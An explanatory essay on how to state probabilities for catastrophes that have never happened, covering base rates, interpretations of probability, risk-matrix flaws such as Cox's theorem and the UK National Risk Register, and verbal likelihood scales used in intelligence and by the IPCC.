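# How to express the probability of catastrophes that have never happened

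## What it means to give a probability to something that has never happened

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. For common hazards, people estimate it by counting. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of having an accident next year from how often similar drivers had accidents in past years. Counting doesn't work for a nuclear reactor of a design that nobody has built, which has no accident record, or for human extinction, which has never happened. A regulator still has to decide whether to license the reactor, and a government still has to decide how much to spend on protection against pandemics, asteroids or artificial intelligence (AI). So people express the likelihood of such events as words ("remote"), boxes on a coloured grid, powers of ten, percentages and ranges. Whether any of these formats works depends on what the number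 or word is supposed to mean, which is not obvious.

### Base rates and reference classes

The *base rate* of an event is how often it has occurred among comparable past cases. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the one at hand. For example, hydrologists routinely estimate how large a flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year by fitting a statistical curve to the highest flow recorded each year at a river gauge, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. The reference class is the river's own past. Even with this reference class, the estimate is uncertain. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range for that flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. If a town has paved over the fields upstream since the record began, the early years are also no longer quite comparable.

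Somebody has to choose the class, and different choices give different numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs among those classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that do not rest on counting. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that people construct probabilities, so there is no single true value to find. That may settle the philosophical question, but a regulator would still have to decide which number to use.

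When people say that an event has "no base rate", they usually mean that every available reference class is a poor match, but how poor varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a spectrum. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next toss. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% or so depending on which past data is used, which insurers can tolerate. The past is a less reliable guide to geopolitical events, and AI-caused extinction, for which they think no reference class is usable, is at the far end.

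A new reactor design is fairly close to the insurers' case. Nobody has run it, but operators have run other reactors for decades, and many of its pumps and valves will be of types that have failure records. But no record covers how the parts behave together in the new layout. A pathogen never seen before is further from the insurers' case. Epidemiologists know something about how often new diseases have appeared and how earlier ones spread, but this one might differ from the others in the very traits that would make it catastrophic.

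Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can defensibly estimate the probability of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts. They relate the energy of these impacts to how often they occur, then extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. An unprecedented event can therefore have a usable base rate, as long as something well understood, in this case physics, links it to events that have happened before.

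### Long-run frequency and degree of belief

On one view, a probability is a long-run frequency, so a coin has a 50% chance of heads if heads would make up half of a very long series of tosses. Richard von Mises, who held a strict form of this view, thought that the "probability of death" of one particular person had no meaning. By that standard, the probability that humanity goes extinct this century has no meaning either, since there is only one humanity and one such century.

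On the other view, a probability is a degree of belief, which the statistician Bruno de Finetti defined in terms of bets. If someone would be equally happy to buy or sell, for $5, a bet that pays $100 if an event happens, their degree of belief in the event is 5%. This definition works for one-off events. It also gives people a reason to make their degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, because doing so protects them from combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone gives 3% to each of two catastrophes that cannot both happen, but only 4% to "one or the other". An opponent can buy the combined bet from them for $4, sell them the two separate bets for $3 each, and keep $2 whatever happens.

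Requiring people to be consistent does not narrow the range of probabilities much, because a person who gives extinction one chance in five and a person who gives it one in a million can both be consistent. Bets on the end of the world also have a practical flaw, since the winner could not collect. People have placed them anyway. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain made a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

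The statistician David Spiegelhalter thinks the frequency view fits only a few things, such as roulette wheels, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. Spiegelhalter (2024) argues in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* that all other probabilities are judgements built on assumptions, rather than estimates of a true value in the world. If he is right, the flood figure and the extinction figure are both judgements, but the amount of evidence behind them differs enormously, and the percentages alone don't show that difference.

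### Randomness and ignorance

Spiegelhalter asks audiences for the probability that a coin will land heads, and people say 50–50. Then he flips it, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate before repeating the same answer. No randomness is left once the coin has landed, so the second answer expresses only the audience's ignorance of the result.

Engineers call the two ingredients *aleatory* uncertainty (randomness in the world itself) and *epistemic* uncertainty (ignorance about the world). Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress the practical difference in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, which is that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. For example, measuring the wind on a building for longer improves the estimate of how much the wind varies, but doesn't make it vary less.

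Most real problems involve both randomness and incomplete knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and must estimate the chance of rolling a star.

- One in three of the visible faces has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the likelihood.
- Only one face out of six is known to have a star, so the evidence positively supports no more than 1/6.
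- Four faces might have one, so a star could be as likely as 4/6.

Lohn calls the second and third figures Belief and Plausibility. Even the 1/3 assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Assuming instead that each hidden face is equally likely to be starred or blank gives 5/12, or about 42%. The roll is random, but these answers differ only because we don't know what is on the hidden faces, and turning the die over would remove the differences.

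The same thing happens in engineering, with larger consequences. Li and colleagues work through a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. This figure depends on the engineers' estimates as well as on the structure. If they have misjudged the average strength by just 10%, the same formula gives about 1 in 100 for a true average of 45 and about 1 in 1,700 for a true average of 55, a seventeenfold difference.

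Lohn concludes that probability is often the wrong way to describe the risk of AI catastrophe, where most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The covered coin example suggests a milder conclusion. People can sensibly give a probability to something they know little about, but a single number doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and so how far the number might move if somebody learned more.

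### Which event, and by when

In 2002 researchers stopped 750 people in five cities and asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that rain falls on 30% of days like tomorrow. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this meaning. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain over 30% of the area, and one woman in Berlin said that if you saw 100 clouds, 30 would be black. The respondents understood the percentage but disagreed about what it was a percentage of.

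*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people estimating AI risk use "doom" to mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Someone could think collapse fairly likely and extinction almost impossible, so their probability of "doom" would depend on which meaning they used.

The time window matters just as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) runs its model once with a 75% chance of catastrophe, from the AI Futures Project, and once with 25%, from the forecasters at Samotsvety. The 75% figure is for catastrophe over about a year and a half of AI development at full speed. The 25% figure is for a takeover by misaligned AI at any time up to 2100. Using both is a fair way to test a model, but they differ partly because they are estimates of different things, and the percentages alone don't show how much of the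 gap this explains.

Converting between windows takes one formula. Suppose an event has probability *p* in any one year, the same every year. The chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *P* of at least one occurrence is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With the 1%-a-year flood and a 30-year mortgage, this gives 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, which is the figure USGS quotes to homeowners.

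Solving the formula for *p* gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the 74th root of 0.95 is about 0.99931, so *p* is about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,400. Dividing 5% by 74 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is only accurate for small probabilities. A 75% chance over 18 months is 7.4% a month, while division would give 4.2%.

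Analysts often work with a *hazard rate* instead, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, that adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. Readers can easily confuse 1% a month with 1% a year. *Frequency* is a closely related quantity, which in risk analysis usually means the expected number of occurrences per year.

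All this assumes a constant rate, which may be badly wrong for a new technology. Suppose the whole 5% falls within five years, while the technology passes through a dangerous stage. The annual probability is then about 1% in those years, about 15 times the average, and zero in the other 69. No year has a probability of 1 in 1,400. Anyone who used that figure to decide how much protection to buy would buy too little for the five dangerous years and too much for the rest of the century.

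Models of AI risk tend to concentrate the hazard in a short period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives rapid AI development a 75% chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months. Spread evenly, that hazard gives each of those months about a 29% chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet, the same as the whole period before them. The inputs are judgements rather than measurements. But a yearly average would hide when the danger comes, which is the most important thing a government can learn from the model.

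### Why factors of ten matter

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are three orders of magnitude apart. As percentages they are 0.1% and 0.0001%, which differ by about as much as 50% and 50.1%. Readers can easily treat both as "very unlikely" and overlook that the first is a thousand times as likely as the second.

The difference between a probability of one in a thousand and one in a million matters little if the event would kill ten people. The expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the loss) is 0.01 at the higher probability and 0.00001 at the lower. If the event would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are eight million and eight thousand. A safeguard that removed the danger completely would save, on average, a thousand times as many lives at the higher probability. Expected loss is not the only guide to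 a decision, but the thousandfold difference matters under any rule that gives weight to the size of a loss. People do disagree on this scale. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%, which is 250 times as high.

A format for stating small probabilities can hide differences that people know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of measuring beliefs by bets whose prize divides into only 100 parts. This method cannot distinguish a logical contradiction from a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 256. A form whose lowest box reads "under 1%" has the same defect. Engineers might have excellent evidence that one hazard is a thousand times more likely than another, but if both are under 1%, they would have to tick the same box for each.

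The opposite failure is to suggest knowledge that nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people tend to trust a quantified estimate more than a verbal one, even when the number is a guess, because numbers usually come from some method. Finer scales solve the first problem but make this one worse. Arithmetic also makes it worse. The 5% chance over 74 years converts to 1 in 1,443 a year, which looks more precise but is still a hunch if the 5% was one.

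## Risk matrices and what wide probability bands hide

People who don't trust themselves to name an exact probability often name a range instead. A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood on one side, divided into bands such as "5 to 25%", and the severity of the consequences on the other. An assessor puts each risk in one of the boxes. Armed forces, construction firms and national governments use these grids. Wide bands are attractive because an assessor who ticks "5 to 25%" claims no more knowledge than they have. But wide bands hide differences in probability, most of all when an event is very unlikely and very destructive.

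### How the UK government builds its matrix

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face. The government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026. It has 95 entries, and a companion volume, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the method. Slow-building problems, such as climate change and the effects of AI, are covered in a separate analysis.

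Each entry starts with a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of the event that officials find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, it is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half of the population. Without this rule, officials might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to an internal UK Government document on the method of an earlier edition, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has published.

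Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks they use two years, because malicious threats change faster. They base the estimates for accidents on data, models and expert analysis. For attacks they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. The resulting percentage gives a score from 1 to 5. The last two columns below convert each band to a yearly probability, assuming a constant rate.

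| Score | Chance within the period | Per year, accidents and natural hazards | Per year, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 1 in 2,500 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 98 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 39 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 98 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 39 to 1 in 7.5 |
| 5 | above 25% | above 1 in 18 | above 1 in 7.5 |

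The other axis, impact, combines seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* groups deaths into five classes: 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The 2026 edition still scores scenarios with up to 200 deaths as 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

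A scenario's likelihood and impact scores determine its box in the matrix. The pandemic scenario has a likelihood of 5–25% and the top impact score, "catastrophic". Local bodies build similar grids for their own areas. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same likelihood bands and adds a colour to each box to show one of four ratings, from "low" to "critical".

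Each step along either axis of the matrix is roughly a fivefold increase, so both axes are logarithmic. An older edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, used tenfold steps for likelihood.

### What disappears inside the bands

The lowest likelihood band, which scores 1, has no lower limit. A natural hazard with a yearly probability of 1 in 3,000 has a 0.17% chance of happening in five years, so it falls in this band. A hazard with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million also scores 1, though it is about 33,000 times less likely.

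In practice, officials may never list anything as unlikely as the second hazard. For the earlier edition, the internal document generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance within the next year or, for attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. If officials still apply this rule, the register omits anything rarer than 1 in 100,000, and its lowest band for accidents runs from there to 1 in 2,500. That is a 40-fold range, compared with fivefold for the bands above it. The same document wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%. The correct figure is 0.001%, a hundred times higher. The error would not be visible on the matrix, because both figures belong in the bottom band.

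At the other end, the top impact class has no upper limit. A scenario that kills 1,100 people and one that kills 30 million, a little under half of the UK's population, both score 5. Because both ends are open, the same box can hold risks with very different expected deaths. If the smaller disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million, the expected number of deaths is 0.000011 a year. If the larger has a yearly probability of 1 in 3,000, it is 10,000 a year, about 900 million times as many. Expected deaths vary far less within the closed boxes, by a factor of about 25 in the box for 1–5% and 41–200 deaths.

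Scoring attacks over two years and accidents over five also distorts comparisons. The government uses a single 1-to-5 scale so that readers can compare the two "like-for-like", but when an attack and an accident have the same percentage, the attack's yearly rate is 2.5 times the accident's. For example, an attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, while an accident with the same yearly rate has a 9.7% chance over five years and scores 4. Earlier registers used two years for both, and the government later lengthened only the period for non-malicious risks, as Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* reported. A longer period suits rare accidents, but the register would need a yearly rate beside each score to keep the comparison fair.

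Scores also depend on how finely officials divide up the risks. Suppose a failure of the water supply has a 6% chance over five years, which scores 4. If officials split it into three scenarios, one for each possible cause, and each has a 2% chance, all three score 3, even though the water supply is no safer. In the bottom band, ten independent scenarios with a 0.19% chance each would all score 1, but the chance that at least one happens is 1.9%, which would score 3. The register splits some risks, such as coastal, river and surface water flooding, because the impacts or the planning differ. That makes sense for planners, but nobody can read the total risk of flooding from the matrix.

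Grouping risks can also understate their combined probability. To protect sensitive information, the government merges some security risks into one entry and plots the average of their scores. Two attacks that score 1 and 5 for likelihood would average 3, or "1–5%", even though the chance that at least one of them happens is above 25%.

The same thing can happen when assessors divide a single event into severity classes. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting, in which any probability below 10% counts as "unlikely" and triggers no warning. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain therefore produces no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Another forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, produces a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke fix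 this by making the classes overlap, as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The first forecast's probabilities are then 27%, 18% and 9%, and the first two exceed the threshold.

The UK register avoids this exact problem for most risks because it gives them only a single scenario, but its worst-case rule creates a related one. Before anyone assigns a probability, whoever writes the scenario excludes the extremes they consider "highly unlikely", a term the published method does not define with a number. For a pandemic or a war, those extremes may account for most of the expected deaths. Choosing a milder scenario also lowers the impact and raises the likelihood.

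### Cox's theorem

Some of these faults come from the UK's choice of bands, but others affect any grid. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what the colours on a matrix can and cannot show, and Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument step by step. In this argument, probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. Each box is green (lowest priority), red (highest) or a colour in between.

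Cox's first requirement, *weak consistency*, is that every risk in a red box must be larger than every risk in a green box. This rules out many real matrices, because a red box and a green box can't share an edge. Suppose a red box covers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, the green box below it covers 0.4 to 0.6, and both cover consequences from 0.4 to 0.6. A risk near the top right corner of the green box, with 0.59 on both scales, has a size (probability times consequence) of 0.35. A risk near the bottom left corner of the red box, with a probability of 0.61 and a consequence of 0.41, has a size of 0.25. This happens because a line that joins risks of equal size slopes downwards, since a lower probability has to go with a worse consequence. The edges of boxes are horizontal or vertical, so the line always cuts across them.

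Weak consistency also means that no box in the lowest-likelihood row can be red. The row starts at a probability of zero, so even the box for the worst consequences contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than some in the green boxes. The same goes for the column with the mildest consequences.

The second requirement, *betweenness*, is that a risk whose probability and consequence both grow steadily must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. No 2×2 grid can meet it. The third, *consistent colouring*, is based on the idea that risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because the lines connecting risks of equal size never follow the edges of the boxes. Cox therefore enforces it only for red and green boxes. A box must be red if the lines through it also pass through other red boxes but never through green ones, and the reverse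 holds for green.

Together, the requirements mean that every box in the lowest-likelihood row and the mildest-consequence column must be green, and no box in the next row or column can be red. With three colours, a 3×3 grid has only one valid colouring, with five green boxes, three yellow and one red, in the corner where likelihood and consequence are highest. A 4×4 grid also has only one, with seven green, five yellow and four red.

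On a matrix that meets Cox's requirements, the least likely catastrophe has the same colour as the most trivial mishap. An organisation might well want to colour the catastrophe's box red because the consequences would be so terrible, but then some of its red risks will be smaller than some of its green ones.

### How often a matrix gets the order wrong

Cox's best-known claim is that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare "less than 10%" of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. For most pairs, then, the ratings alone do not guarantee which risk is larger. This does not mean that matrices rank 90% of pairs wrongly, because many of those pairs get the same rating and many of the others are in the right order.

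The valid 3×3 grid shows how different the two claims are. Suppose hazards are spread evenly across the grid, with no link between probability and consequence, and someone picks two of them at random.

- In about 12% of pairs, one hazard is red and the other green. These are the only pairs whose order the colours guarantee.
- In about 43%, both hazards have the same colour, so the colours don't rank them at all.
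- In the other 44% or so, the colours differ by one step, and the order is probable but not certain.

Only about 1% of pairs come out in the wrong order, so under these assumptions the main fault is that so many hazards tie. Cox calls this *range compression*, which means giving identical ratings to risks of very different sizes.

Risk matrices often rank hazards wrongly when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Suppose a 2×2 matrix divides both scales at 0.5 and rates a hazard "low" if both values are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Suppose too that each hazard's probability and consequence add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.40 and a consequence of 0.35 has a size of 0.14, the product of the two, and rates as low. A hazard with 0.60 and 0.15 has a size of 0.09 and rates as medium. The matrix wrongly orders every pair of these hazards that it rates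 differently, whereas a coin toss would order half of them correctly on average.

Cox describes matrices as "worse than useless" in such cases. The example is extreme, but the pattern is common. Small floods happen more often than large ones, and so do small fires and epidemics. The even spread assumed in the first calculation therefore makes matrices look better than they are, at least for the hazards that governments worry about.

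### Logarithmic and open-ended axes

Cox's axes run from 0 to 1, and neither of the UK's axes does, so it is worth checking which results still apply.

The ban on red boxes next to green ones still holds on logarithmic axes. It requires only that lines of equal risk slope downwards, which they do whenever a higher probability and a worse consequence both make a risk larger. The ban would therefore hold even if a government decided that one disaster with a million deaths was worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each.

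The rule that the lowest-likelihood row can't be red no longer holds if the row has a minimum probability above zero. Suppose the row runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and the worst class of consequences runs from 100 million to a billion deaths. The box where they meet then represents between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. The box for a 10–100% chance of one to ten deaths represents between 0.1 and 10. It would be consistent to colour the first box red and the second green.

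The UK's lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, and its top impact class has no upper limit. The box where they meet contains risks smaller than some green ones and risks larger than some red ones, so neither colour would be consistent. It has to have an intermediate colour, which gives no guidance on what to do. The government's planners seem to have run into much the same problem. Their internal method called for specific plans for red risks and generic plans for milder ones, but left the choice to "evidence based judgement" for risks that were significant but less likely. That is a sensible instruction, but the matrix then doesn't help with the risks that are hardest to judge.

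Logarithmic axes still allow ranking errors in the closed boxes, but they limit the size of those errors. A scenario with a 4.8% chance of 190 deaths scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and has 9.1 expected deaths. A scenario with a 5.2% chance of 45 deaths scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and has 2.3 expected deaths. The second scenario has the higher total score but only about a quarter of the expected deaths. If both axes use fivefold bands and the total is the sum of the two scores, such an error can never exceed a factor of five.

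On a logarithmic scale, each extra point already stands for a multiplication, so the scores should be added, even though project managers often define risk as probability times impact. A risk that scores 3 for both probability and impact and a risk that scores 1 for probability and 5 for impact both add up to 6, and they would be of similar size if the end bands were as wide as the others. Multiplying the scores gives 9 and 5, so the rare catastrophe ranks below the mid-sized risk purely because of the arithmetic.

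### Where the boundaries fall

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied the oil and gas industry's risk matrices and criticised their rankings as arbitrary. According to *Risk management*, a synopsis in the industry journal JPT, there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, so many practitioners take them from their company's best-practice documents. Most of the papers the three researchers examined also broke the rules of consistent colouring, and some had red boxes that were less risky than some of their yellow ones.

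The choice of bands can change how two hazards rank. Suppose hazard X has a 3% chance of killing 150 people, and hazard Y has a 0.9% chance of killing 700. On the UK's bands, X scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while Y scores 2 and 4, so their totals are equal. If the bands instead change at powers of ten (0.1%, 1% and 10%, and 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths), both hazards fall in the same impact band but X falls in a higher likelihood band, so X ranks first. If they change at 0.5% and 5%, and at 50 and 500 deaths, both fall in the same likelihood band but Y falls in a higher impact band, so Y ranks first. All three sets of bands are reasonable. The expected deaths are 4.5 for X and 6.3 for Y, a small enough difference that ranking them wrongly might not matter much. With an open-ended band, the scores could hide a far larger difference.

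Boundaries also affect which safeguards look worthwhile. Reducing a hazard's probability from 5.5% to 4.5% moves it from score 4 to score 3, so the improvement is visible on the chart. Reducing a catastrophe's yearly probability from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000 removes 99% of the risk but leaves it in the same box. Cox concludes that organisations can't allocate money well from the categories alone. The boxes also don't show what each safeguard would cost.

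### What the trials found

All this assumes that readers can read the grid. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments, with fictional flood risks and the UK register's likelihood bands.

In the first, 1,426 people saw the risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square boxes, a "logarithmic" matrix whose boxes grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Average scores were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the square, 7.8 for the logarithmic and 7.2 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

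The second experiment, with 1,273 people, dropped the square boxes and tested the labels on the axes. Half of the participants saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, which shows the fivefold steps, and they scored an average of 10.4 out of 18, compared with 7.6 for the first group. The effect size (Cohen's *f*) was 0.41 for the labels and 0.09 for the format. One set of questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read off the new labels. Without those questions the labels' effect fell to 0.34, so they seem to have helped with other questions too.

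The grid helped less than its popularity suggests. With the new labels and a separate key, people who read only text averaged 10.9, slightly more than those who saw either matrix with the same labels and key. Putting the explanations on the axes raised the logarithmic matrix's average to 11.1, about the same as the text with a separate key, but putting them into the text made it longer and lowered its average to 9.2. Even the best groups got about two-fifths of the questions wrong.

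The participants were members of the public, and most had no experience with matrices. Each grid showed only one or two risks, whereas the real register has dozens, and a picture may help more when there are many risks to compare. Sutherland and colleagues also did not test colours. Still, the evidence for changing the labels is much stronger than for changing the shape of the boxes. The UK government draws boxes of increasing size but still labels them 1 to 5.

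### The case for matrices, and how to improve them

Talbot, a risk management practitioner, accepts most of Cox's criticisms but thinks they miss the purpose of matrices. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps people in a workshop focused and gets them to discuss the risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a separate reply to the critics, Talbot compares their work to a laboratory study of how much of a drug is lethal, which does not show how people use the drug in practice. Cox's test with random pairs of hazards does differ greatly from a workshop of engineers who know their plant.

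The UK government makes a more modest claim for its own matrix, describing the register as a planning tool and not a prediction in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. Many of the scenarios would require the same resources, such as hospital capacity, emergency shelter and stockpiles. It makes little difference to decisions about these resources whether one scenario has a yearly probability of 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 30,000, because the others justify the spending anyway.

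This defence is convincing for shared needs, but not for a safeguard that protects against only one catastrophe, because the decision to buy that safeguard depends on the probability that the matrix hides. As for workshops, Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and the trials by Sutherland and colleagues measured comprehension rather than the quality of professionals' decisions. Talbot may be right that the discussion is what matters, but people could have the same discussion using a better chart. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that matrices have a reputation as the best tool when data is scarce. Scarce data justifies using ranges, but not leaving the lowest range without a lower limit.

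Several of the faults have simple fixes. Officials could put a yearly rate beside each score, which would make attacks and accidents comparable. They could add scores instead of multiplying them, and label the axes 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. They could also give the total probability for a group of related scenarios next to the separate entries, so splitting a risk would no longer make it look smaller.

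The UK matrix's lowest probability band and top impact class are open-ended. To separate a yearly probability of 1 in 3,000 from one of 1 in 100 million, the UK would have to split the lowest band into seven, each spanning a factor of five. It would also have to split the top impact class into seven to separate a thousand deaths from the loss of the whole population. The result would be an 11×11 grid with most of its 121 boxes empty. It would be simpler to plot each risk as a point on a graph with logarithmic axes.

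In the individual entries, the government already draws lines out from each point to show the uncertainty, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside factors that might change the result. One entry in the 2026 edition has a likelihood range from 1% to over 25%, Infosecurity Magazine reported, so it covers three of the five bands, which a reader who saw only the box would not know. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the line might cross several orders of magnitude, and it would show how little we know more accurately than a box labelled "below 0.2%".

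The overlapping classes that Taggart and Wilke propose would also help with the worst-case rule. For a pandemic, officials could give the chance of at least 1,000 deaths, at least 100,000 and at least 10 million, instead of describing one scenario and discarding the extremes. Taggart and Wilke also devised a scoring method that compares forecasters' probabilities with what happened and rewards accuracy. Weather forecasters can find out within days how well they did, but nobody can score a forecast of 10 million deaths this way, because there are no past cases to check it against and, hopefully, there never will be.

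## Words for very unlikely events

Officials who don't want to commit to a percentage can use a word such as "unlikely" or "remote" instead. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists do this so often that they have drawn up scales assigning each word a range of probabilities. These scales are useful for events that might well happen, but the ranges for their lowest words are far too broad for rare catastrophes, and readers often misunderstand the words anyway.

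### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". The Board of National Estimates had worked over the wording. Sherman Kent, a board member, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own were 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

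Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They started again from the numbers and settled on five steps:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
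- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

The lowest step on Kent's scale covers 2% to 12%, and below it is only "impossibility", at 0%, so an analyst who put an event at 1 in 1,000 had no word for it. This probably mattered little to Kent, whose readers mostly wanted to know whether a foreign government would do something it was seriously considering.

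Kent also wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to write "barely possible" or "a distinct possibility". "Possible" means that an event could happen, without indicating how likely it is. In a ten-horse race, it is possible for any horse to win, even a lame one. Kent hoped that the word would at least prompt some contingency planning.

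The agencies never adopted the chart as a standard glossary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey from the same period in which analysts generally agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed considerably about other expressions.

### Where the official scales stop

US intelligence analysts must now choose probability terms from a fixed, official scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has its own scale.

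| Scale | Lowest term | Range | Next main term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| UK intelligence (PHIA) | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| IPCC | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | very unlikely | 0–10% |

None of the three scales has a separate word for anything rarer than 1 in 100. The US scale starts at 1%, so strictly speaking it has no term for 1 in 1,000. Yet under the same directive, analysts should pay particular attention to alternatives when "low probability events could produce high-impact results". On the British and IPCC scales, the lowest term covers everything down to zero, so probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion get the same word, although the first is ten million times the second.

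The scales also define some terms differently, so a government that receives both US intelligence and IPCC reports can't assume that a term means the same thing in both. US intelligence analysts call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", but the IPCC calls it only "unlikely", which covers 0–33% on its scale. The IPCC calls an event with a 3% chance "very unlikely", while US analysts call it "remote".

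Words can refer to much lower probabilities if somebody defines them that way. In the European Union, a "very rare" side effect of a medicine is one that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Aviation regulators require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. They define "remote" as between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, whereas the US intelligence agencies use the same word for 1–5%.

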